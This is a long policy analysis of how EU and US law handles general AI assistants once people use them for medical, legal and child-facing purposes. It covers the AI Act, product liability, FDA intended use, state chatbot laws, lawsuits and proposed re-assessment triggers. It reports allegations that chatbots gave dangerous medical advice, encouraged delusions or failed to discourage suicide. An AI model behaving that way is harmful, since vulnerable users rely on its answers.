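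Emergency triage is the main exception, because Annex III lists it directly. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks a mental health chatbot could be covered if it judged how urgent a crisis was and directed the response. The draft excludes tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls. An assistant that tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance makes a similar judgement about urgency, but it would be high-risk only if emergency triage were part of its intended purpose.

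The legal entries in Annex III cover systems that assist judges or help resolve disputes out of court, but not systems that give people legal advice. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline from an assistant is therefore not covered, even though she may lose her home as a result. One explanation is that most listed uses involve an organisation judging a person, as abeldantas points out, whereas the tenant is asking for help with her own affairs. Most people who ask health questions are doing the same.

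When children use an AI system, the rules that apply depend heavily on the product. A companion chatbot on a phone falls in the Act's transparency tier, where the main duty is to tell users they are talking to an AI. The same model inside a toy could count as a safety component if its failure would endanger a child. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures and serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so the model in a talking toy could qualify, but one that only recommends music would not. All systems, whatever their declared purpose, are also subject to the Act's ban on causing significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age.

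The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it. Companion chat may get more attention, since members of the Advisory Forum discussed it as a possible topic for their advice in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). CDT Europe has argued that the draft guidelines' interpretation of the existing list is too narrow.

### Postponed rules and missing guidance

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

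The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus didn't move this cut-off, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out, so a system launched in early 2027 is not exempt. A change in use alone would not end the exemption, because it depends on design. The exemption matters less for assistants whose providers regularly replace the underlying model, since a replacement could well count as a significant design change.

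As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the final guidelines. The consultation closed on 23 July, after business groups had complained that the draft might cover general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission has said that it will adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026, although Slaughter and May found no formal timetable. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a customer becomes a provider, but it does not appear to have published those either.

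Certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using them, and must update it if relevant circumstances change during use. A draft template for the assessment has been published. The duty to update is one of the few in the AI Act that respond to how a system is actually used after launch, but it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. An employer whose staff gradually started asking an ordinary AI assistant about their health would not have to complete an assessment.

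### Liability for foreseeable use

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer than the AI Act to covering the ibuprofen question. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

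Courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, and this can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The directive's preamble gives the foreseeable behaviour of children as an example. A provider can therefore exclude medical questions from its assistant's intended purpose under the AI Act and still face a claim over a medical answer. A provider that has counted 50,000 health conversations a day will struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable.

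Under the directive, an employee who suffered internal bleeding after bad advice about ibuprofen could claim for her injury. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for companion chatbots. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost money because of bad legal advice would have to rely on national law.

In claims over a chatbot's answers, it will still be difficult to decide whether a dangerous answer counts as a defect in the software. According to the preamble, information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A provider might argue that a wrong answer is just information. The employee could reply that the assistant is designed to produce answers, so a dangerous answer shows that the software itself is defective. European courts have not yet settled the question.

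The directive makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This presumption will help claimants less with an ordinary assistant, because the AI Act sets few safety requirements for systems that aren't high-risk.

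Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is liable as if it were the manufacturer. The directive doesn't require anyone to re-assess an assistant when its use changes, but it gives providers a financial reason to test the health answers their users already rely on, about a year before the first of the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect.

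## Who answers for unplanned medical, legal and child-facing use in the United States?

No general US law requires anyone to re-assess an AI assistant when people start asking it medical or legal questions, or when children start using it. The company behind it mostly answers for such use afterwards, in court. The FDA can regulate software as a medical device only if the company intends it for medical use, and it has so far not regulated general chatbots. States license doctors and lawyers, and several have passed laws on companion chatbots.

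### How the FDA infers what a firm intends

Under US law, a product is a medical device if the firm behind it intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other purposes. The FDA wouldn't have to accept the office assistant provider's word if it said the product was intended only for emails, meetings and spreadsheets. Under the current text of 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*), the test is the firm's "objective intent", which officials and courts infer from what the firm says and how it designs and sells the product. They can also consider the firm's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose it never advertised.

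When the FDA revised its rule on intended uses in 2021, it rejected some commenters' request that it consider only advertising claims. Its explanation in the Federal Register, *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), lists cases in which the label was missing or misleading. Some sellers offered unlabeled balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, and others sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption". Courts accepted that both products could count as drugs. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, the court considered who actually bought the gloves and how they used them.

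A disclaimer would therefore give the office assistant's provider little protection if its sales staff showed hospitals how to diagnose patients with the assistant. The outcome is less clear if the provider merely knows that the assistant handles 50,000 health conversations a day. Under the regulation, a firm is not considered to intend a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using its device that way. But this exception covers only devices already legally on the market for some medical use. The office assistant isn't one, and most of the people asking it about their health aren't health care providers.

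The maker of an authorised heart monitor can know that doctors use it for a purpose outside its authorisation without that knowledge alone counting as intent, but the provider of an office assistant has no such guarantee. That doesn't make the assistant a medical device. In most of the cases the FDA cites, the product had few other plausible uses or the seller was hiding the real one, whereas 95% of the assistant's conversations are about something other than health. The provider's knowledge of health use would probably matter more if the provider also added a feature for uploading blood tests or ran an advertisement showing a worried parent.

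A product's intended use can also change after it goes on sale. If a reseller offered the office assistant to clinics as a symptom checker, the reseller would have its own intended use for the product and would have to supply suitable labelling. This resembles the European rule that a customer who changes a system's purpose can become its provider.

In practice, the FDA has not applied the test this broadly. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

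### Off-label use has a doctor in the middle

Smith and Price compared unplanned uses of language models with off-label prescribing. The comparison is useful because the FDA has explained why it tolerates off-label use. In its Federal Register notice, the agency said that health care providers weigh the possible benefits and risks for each patient, and that it generally doesn't seek to interfere with their judgement.

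| | Off-label prescribing | Health question to a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier review | Regulators have cleared the product for at least one medical use, or exempted it | Usually none for any medical use |
| Who decides | A licensed professional | The user |
| What that person can judge | The patient's history and the drug's known risks | Her own symptoms, but perhaps not which facts matter |
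| After a bad decision | The patient can sue for malpractice, and a state board can act against the licence | The user can try to sue the company |
| The firm's knowledge of the use | Not enough on its own to show intent | No equivalent protection |

The doctor also affects whom a company has to warn. Under the learned intermediary rule, a prescription drug maker in most states can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. The office assistant's provider has no doctor to warn, so any caution about ibuprofen and blood thinners has to persuade the employee herself, who already wants the tablets.

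A doctor's involvement doesn't guarantee good evidence. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. But a doctor can ask about other medicines, notice that the treatment isn't working and answer for the decision.

### Wellness apps, tools for clinicians and everything else

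Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic conditions can still be devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements if the products are low-risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The FDA updated this policy in *General Wellness* (January 2026).

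The other main exclusion is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health care professionals make decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

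The FDA revised its guidance on decision support on the same day as its wellness policy. Its commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but the agency kept many of its existing policies, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One real change, according to another law firm, Hooper Lundy, is that the FDA will not enforce its requirements against software that gives a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

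A general assistant doesn't fit neatly into either exclusion, because people can use it in ways that fit one, the other or neither. An employee who asks the office assistant how to sleep better is using it as a wellness tool. A company doctor who asks about a drug interaction and gets an answer with its sources is using it much like decision support. An employee who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner fits neither exclusion, because her question is about treatment and no professional will review the answer. Her conversation falls outside device regulation only because the provider doesn't intend the assistant for medical use.

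Companies have good reason to keep their generative AI tools outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many firms are limiting their tools to administrative work until the rules are clearer. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' data into personal wellness advice, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

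### Should developers or clinicians be responsible?

In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), sets no requirements and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

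Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In 2025, the American Medical Association had already called for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors, arguing that worries about liability "create hesitation around adoption". According to MedTech Dive, medical groups told the FDA in an earlier consultation that manufacturers should do the reporting once a device is in use, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules.

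The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, is more concerned about which products count as medical devices. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to check whether each software function meets the legal definition of a device, including the exclusions, before considering its risk. It warns that a badly calibrated framework "risks delaying patient access to beneficial tools, chilling investment", or letting other countries take the lead. It also worries that sharp boundaries between risk categories might lead manufacturers to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

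The Chamber also objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. It would judge risk by how an answer leads to action and whether a qualified person reviews it first. For example, it contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. This distinction is sensible, and it places the employee's question to the office assistant at the riskier end, because she wants to take the tablets tonight and nobody will check the answer.

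The FDA could accept both of these positions, since one concerns who is responsible for a device and the other concerns what a device is. Developers would then be fully responsible for a fairly small group of products that excludes general assistants. MedTech Dive reports that Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

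The doctors' and hospitals' argument is strongest for faults in the underlying model, which a clinic can't inspect, and weaker for decisions about where and how to use a tool. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working and hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly. "Developer" can also mean two companies, one that trains a general model and another that builds a medical device on it. The FDA is considering a scheme in which model developers could give the agency confidential information. The company seeking authorisation for the device would still have to show that the device is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

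States traditionally regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's powers extend to devices that can do a doctor's job.

### Practising without a licence

State licensing laws regulate activities, so they could in principle cover a chatbot that gives professional advice. However, they were written for people who can pass an exam, lose a licence and be fined.

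Some states have adapted their rules for AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops companies from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest their AI has a health care licence. The law could affect the customised "doctor" chatbots that Chu and colleagues found. Illinois went further in August 2025, barring companies from providing or advertising therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. An assistant that nobody advertises as a therapist is a harder case, because a user may bring up her depression halfway through a conversation about her workload.

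Legal advice raises the same problem. Each state defines the practice of law, but most distinguish general information, which anyone can give, from advice about a particular person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book by a non-lawyer, partly because the author had no personal relationship with his readers. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program for drafting wills and other documents amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature quickly exempted such software, provided that it carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

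An assistant can go from giving legal information to giving legal advice within a few messages. A tenant might ask how people challenge evictions, then paste in her landlord's letter and ask for her own deadline. A lawyer would consider an answer to the second question legal advice. The disclaimer in the Texas exemption would not make that answer more accurate.

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, the opposing party in a ChatGPT user's legal dispute, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping the woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that the insurer had to pay to respond to her filings. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

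As drafted, New York Senate Bill 7263 would let users themselves sue for harm caused by a chatbot's substantive advice in law, medicine and several other professions, if it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give that advice. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be a defence. The bill puts liability on whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, and exempts developers that only license their technology to others. The employer in the office assistant case might therefore have to answer for advice that it never wanted the assistant to give.

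The main argument against strict rules is that many people have no lawyer to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. If providers responded to the New York bill by blocking every legal question, some tenants would avoid bad advice, but many more would get no advice at all. A narrower rule could ban chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional licence, as California does for health care, and make companies pay for harm caused by careless answers.

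### State laws on companion chatbots

Child-facing use has led to more new laws than the use of AI for legal advice, although most of them concern AI companions. New York's law on these products took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, adds duties towards users the operator knows are minors, such as reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in 2026.

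Whether these laws cover a general assistant depends heavily on their definitions. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship and excludes those that a company designs and markets mainly for efficiency or research, so this threshold also depends on the declared use. California's law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, but exempts a bot used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

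The office assistant would probably fall outside New York's law however employees used it. In California, it could lose its exemption if an employee's lonely teenager talked to it every night, because it would no longer be used only for productivity. California's wording therefore responds to use drift in a way that New York's doesn't, but it also leaves providers less certain whether the law applies to them, since they can't fully control how people use a product.

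In 2025, California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools. His concern is understandable, since it is very hard to prove that a general-purpose model isn't capable of something.

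Duties that depend on knowing a user's age may never take effect if a system mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult. They also do little for a two-year-old whose parent asks about a fever, because the user is the parent.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

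These are allegations, and the attorneys general would still have to prove what OpenAI told the public, what it knew at the time and how ChatGPT behaved. The independent tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts described earlier support some of the concern about children, but they don't show what happened in the conversations in these complaints or that OpenAI broke the law.

State laws against deceptive business practices generally let an attorney general act over misleading safety claims without proving that a specific answer injured a specific person. But the remedy may affect a company's advertising more than its model, because a company that loses such a case could comply by making weaker safety claims.

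More than a dozen private suits against OpenAI also allege harm to users. In one of the best known, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Among other defences, it argues that he misused the product, because its terms require parental permission for minors and forbid users to bypass its safeguards. So the dispute is partly about whether such use was foreseeable.

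### Negligence, defective products and foreseeable use

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. What counts as reasonable depends on the risks that the company knew about or should have known about, whatever its declared use. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

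B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely do this calculation, but the office assistant example shows how the result depends on use. Suppose that one in 1,000 harmful answers leads to an injury costing $20,000, and that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would prevent 80% of these injuries.

| Health share | Harmful answers a year | Injuries a year | Loss the safeguard would prevent |
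|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18,250 | About 18 | $292,000 |
| 5% | 182,500 | About 183 | $2.92 million |

When health questions make up 0.5% of use, the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents, so leaving it out may be reasonable, but at 5% leaving it out looks careless. The provider's duty has grown with health use, even though neither the model nor its declared use has changed.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. A design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is unreasonably unsafe without it. In many states, those risks include foreseeable misuse, so a chair manufacturer has to expect people to stand on its chairs. An injured employee could argue that a reasonable alternative was easy to find, such as an assistant that asks about other medicines before it discusses a painkiller.

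She would first have to persuade the court that the assistant's answers are part of a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An assistant's answer about ibuprofen conveys ideas, as the book did, but a user may also rely on it as a technical tool, as pilots do with charts.

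A Florida case took a step towards treating chatbots as products. A mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case.

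### Why lawsuits can't replace an assessment

A court usually acts after somebody has been hurt. When a commenter suggested that the FDA could rely more on monitoring products already in use, the agency replied in its 2021 notice that Congress had introduced advance review partly because later remedies don't prevent the harm. It described a man who sold the active ingredient of some cough medicines as a recreational drug. Five of his customers died in the four months his company operated. He went to prison, but an earlier check might have kept the drug from his customers.

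A court studies one conversation closely, including what the user knew, what she did next and whether the answer caused her injury, while assessors estimate how often such answers occur among thousands of users. A court therefore can't treat the fact that 1% of the assistant's health answers are seriously wrong as proof that a particular wrong answer caused an injury, and assessors can't tell from a single terrible conversation whether the rate is 1% or 0.001%.

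Court cases represent the harm as poorly as complaints do, because many harmed users will have deleted the conversation or lost too little money to interest a lawyer.

Lawsuits can still encourage providers to assess new uses early, but they may also discourage some companies from counting those uses. A record of 50,000 health conversations a day could help a plaintiff show that the provider knew about the risk, and help the FDA argue that the provider intended a medical use. Negligence law reduces the advantage of not knowing, because courts consider what a careful company would have known. Legislators could reduce it further by requiring every large provider to keep such counts, so that counting doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

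## What should trigger a new assessment, and what should it test?

A new assessment should start well before risky use reaches the level at which the product would fail, because measuring the shift and running the tests both take time. The office assistant exceeds its limit when health-related use reaches 1% of the total. A trigger at 0.75% would give the provider enough time if that share rose slowly, but not if it rose fast. The assessment should test the finished product in long, realistic conversations and count both dangerous answers and needless refusals as failures.

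No US or EU rule described so far requires this of a general assistant. The FDA has suggested similar tests for medical devices. Under the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models, a change in use is a reason to update a safety report, but the Code covers risks on a much larger scale than a wrong answer about ibuprofen.

### Four ways to deal with unassessed use

A provider can assess its product once, for the most demanding use it can foresee. It can block the uses it hasn't assessed, or re-assess the product when a measured trigger is met. It can also hold some conversations to a stricter standard than others. The table shows what each approach would require if health made up 5% of the office assistant's conversations. At that share, if the provider did nothing, the assistant would give 500 harmful answers a day, when the limit is 100.

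| Approach | What it takes at a 5% health share | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assess once for the most demanding use | Proof before launch that at most 0.2% of health answers are seriously wrong | Assessors overlook a use |
| Block unassessed uses | Stopping at least 80% of health conversations | People ask a less careful chatbot instead |
| Re-assess at a trigger | Starting months before the share passes 1% | The measurement arrives too late |
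| Vary the standard by conversation | Preventing at least 400 of the 500 harmful answers | The detector misses a conversation and nobody notices |

### Assessing once for the most demanding use

A single demanding assessment protects users from the first day, even if no one notices that use has changed. Health questions are easy to foresee because they already make up more than 5% of ChatGPT messages. If the office assistant's provider planned for a 5% share, its limit would allow an error rate of 0.01% ÷ 5% = 0.2% in health answers, a fifth of the current rate.

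Showing that the error rate is this low takes a large test. When a test of n answers finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence, so the provider would need 1,500 health answers without a serious error. A model with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the allowed rate, would still have a 78% chance of making at least one serious error in that many answers. To be fairly sure of passing, the provider would need a larger test that allowed some errors. If the limit applied to health answers alone, the test would need 30,000 answers without a serious error. At five minutes each, doctors would spend 2,500 hours checking them.

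Some providers would abandon a useful office tool rather than pay for that. The assessment would also cover only the uses that somebody thought of. Assessors who prepared for questions about medicines might not have considered custody disputes. Slides by FDA scientists list defining a product's intended use as one of the challenges of generative AI, because its inputs and outputs are open-ended.

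### Blocking what nobody has assessed

Blocking uses a manufacturer hasn't declared keeps the original assessment relevant. In February 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) held a workshop on this with manufacturers, clinicians and patient representatives. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, participants considered disclaimers too weak and wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits. For example, a manufacturer could restrict answers to a fixed list of uses.

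Blocking is probably most reliable when it is built into the product's basic design. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc has a conversational interface with a fixed protocol underneath. That design may explain why MedTech Dive still reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

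A manufacturer can also exclude the patients most at risk. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a mental health product from Limbic that excludes people with psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80. Innolitics expects Limbic to start with lower-risk uses and then expand.

The office assistant has no fixed protocol, so it would have to recognise health questions in ordinary text. Suppose it used the looser detector described earlier, which catches 85% of high-stakes conversations and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones. At a 5% health share, 7,500 health conversations a day would get through and produce 75 harmful answers, which is within the limit. But the assistant would block 232,500 conversations a day, including 190,000 unrelated to health.

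Many of the blocked users would ask someone or something else. If half of the 42,500 turned to a chatbot with the same 1% error rate, they would get about 210 seriously wrong answers a day. The office assistant would pass its assessment, but its users would be only partly safer. The workshop participants recognised this problem and recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would remove the alternative, but also many correct answers for people who can't easily see a doctor.

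### Re-assessing at a trigger

With a trigger, the provider pays for a medical assessment only if people start asking medical questions. It can also test the model on the questions they ask instead of guessing them in advance. But it has to keep measuring use, and people are exposed to the new risk while it measures and tests.

If use rises steadily, the latest safe trigger is:

trigger = failing share − monthly rise × (measurement lag + assessment time)

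Suppose the provider learns the health share three months late, for example because it reports use quarterly and then checks the figures, and an assessment takes two more months. If the share rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, the trigger should be 1% − 0.05% × 5 = 0.75%. The table shows what happens with the same trigger when the share rises faster.

| Monthly rise | Share reaches 0.75% | Provider finds out | Share by then | Share when the assessment ends | Harmful answers a day at that point |
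|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Month 5 | Month 8 | 0.9% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 points | Month 2.5 | Month 5.5 | 1.05% | 1.25% | 125 |
| 0.25 points | Month 1 | Month 4 | 1.5% | 2% | 200 |

If the share rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the formula gives a trigger of 0.5%, which is the share at launch. If the share rises by 0.25 points a month, the formula gives a negative number, so no trigger based on the share would be early enough.

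The measurement lag greatly increases the number of harmful answers above the limit. At the fastest rise in the table, the assistant passes its limit in month 2 and the assessment ends in month 6. Over those four months, the assistant gives about 6,000 more harmful answers than the limit allows. Without the measurement lag, the assessment would end in month 3 and the excess would be fewer than 400. The excess grows with the square of the delay between passing the limit and ending the assessment, because each extra month adds time and raises the daily number of harmful answers.

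A provider can reduce the problem by adding triggers that don't depend on a slow count, such as a customer connecting the assistant to patient records or a credible report of serious harm. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested that clinicians and health systems could act as "smoke detectors", since ordinary users may not know which uses a manufacturer has tested. They also suggested watching customer reviews.

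The trigger should depend on the error rate as well as the share. If the share reached 0.7% and the error rate rose to 1.5%, the assistant would give 105 harmful answers a day and fail without reaching the 0.75% trigger. A provider that later narrowed its definition of "health" could also keep the measured share below the trigger indefinitely.

Publishing the trigger would make it harder to change later. Workshop participants suggested that makers of non-medical products publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a medical device and how they keep its functions from expanding. The office assistant's statement could include its trigger and latest health share, although the MHRA would not enforce it.

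### Letting the standard vary by conversation

Only a standard that varies by conversation can help the employee who asks about ibuprofen tonight. With such a standard, the assistant can ask about her other medicines or switch to a stronger model without waiting for a monthly count. This requires a detector that scans everyone's conversations and raises false alarms. When the detector misses a dangerous question, the assistant answers as usual and the provider may never find out.

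The probe described earlier is more useful at lower health shares than at 5%, where it would still leave 285 harmful answers a day. If the assistant perfectly handled the 43% of high-stakes conversations that the probe catches, the health share at which the assistant fails would rise from 1% to 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75%. If the health share rose by 0.25 percentage points a month, the provider would gain three months, which is the length of the measurement lag.

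The assistant would still be slightly over the safety threshold when the assessment ended in month 6, with 114 harmful answers a day. A language-model monitor that caught 55% of high-stakes conversations would keep the number down to 90. Detection and re-assessment work better together because the monitor reduces harm while the provider assesses the answers. The assessment should also measure the monitor's performance, since these figures assume that harmful answers are no more common in the conversations it misses than in those it catches.

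### The FDA's grid of independence and consequence

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains the most detailed official ideas on how to test such products, but it isn't policy. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" and isn't meant to communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper also doesn't settle which health software counts as a medical device, so it wouldn't bring the office assistant under the agency's rules.

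The FDA describes the core of the paper as "a possible two-axis framework for risk assessment". One axis is how independently a function acts. The least independent functions, such as a heart-risk score, give information without directing anyone. More independent functions direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

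In the paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high, even though the product only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A conversation can move across the grid without any change to the product. When the employee asks how ibuprofen works, the office assistant gives general information. If it then tells her she can take two tablets with her blood thinner, it is directing an action with potentially severe consequences. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA raises this kind of shift and is also considering whether tools for patients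 are riskier because patients are less able to judge the output.

The FDA would look at the substance of an answer, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Participants in the British workshop put more weight on wording, and thought "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not. The FDA's approach seems safer, because a provider could easily train a model to add "may" to every diagnosis without changing what users do next.

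The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which criticises other parts of the paper, calls the grid's two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance". But the grid doesn't yet set a threshold. Covington points out that the paper doesn't state how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

### What the new assessment should test

The FDA would test "the final user-facing device" rather than the underlying model alone. This fits the evidence on health answers, where the same model scored 11 points higher inside a clinical product than by itself. For the office assistant, this means testing the chat window, instructions, detector and any memory together.

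The paper lists ten areas for benchmarking, meaning large-scale tests outside clinical care. These areas cover safety, clinical skill, consistency across users and situations, and the ability to carry out tasks. The table applies six of them to the office assistant.

| Area in the FDA paper | A possible test for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How many messages it takes to advise urgent care as symptoms get worse, and how often it sends people with a mild cold to hospital |
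| Keeping to its scope | Whether a long chat about spreadsheets can slide into advice on a dose |
| Expressing uncertainty | Whether it sounds sure when the medical guidance is disputed or out of date |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks about other medicines before it advises on ibuprofen |
| Consistency | Whether it gives the same advice when someone rewords the question or asks it late in a long chat |
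| Differences between groups | Whether people who write in a dialect or read less well get equally safe advice |

The scope test is the most relevant to use drift. It includes attempts to trick or emotionally pressure the product, and conversations that move away from the declared use over many turns. Over-refusal also counts as a failure, so a product can't pass by declining everything. The agency is also considering the harm from both overstating and understating how urgently someone needs care. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary care, anxiety and lower trust among the possible effects of sending too many people to hospital.

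How well the over-refusal test would protect the office assistant's users depends on how the assistant's scope is defined. If the scope is emails, meetings and spreadsheets, the assistant should help a clinic manager with a staff rota, but refusing the ibuprofen question would count as correct. A test based on the originally declared scope could therefore give an assistant a better score for refusing questions that employees now ask 50,000 times a day. When a trigger is met, the assessor should decide whether the new use belongs in the scope before measuring refusals.

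Benchmarks wouldn't be enough on their own, so the FDA is also considering five ways to check performance in more realistic conditions. A company could test its device on past patient questions, or run it alongside real care with its answers hidden, which the agency calls "shadow deployment". It could also use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective clinical study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study.

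Testing with actors might make a product look better than it is, because an actor with a script may be less likely to leave out important symptoms, as members of the public often did when they used chatbots for medical scenarios. The office assistant's provider would learn more from employees who agree to let doctors review their real health conversations with the assistant.

### Less evidence before launch, more monitoring afterwards

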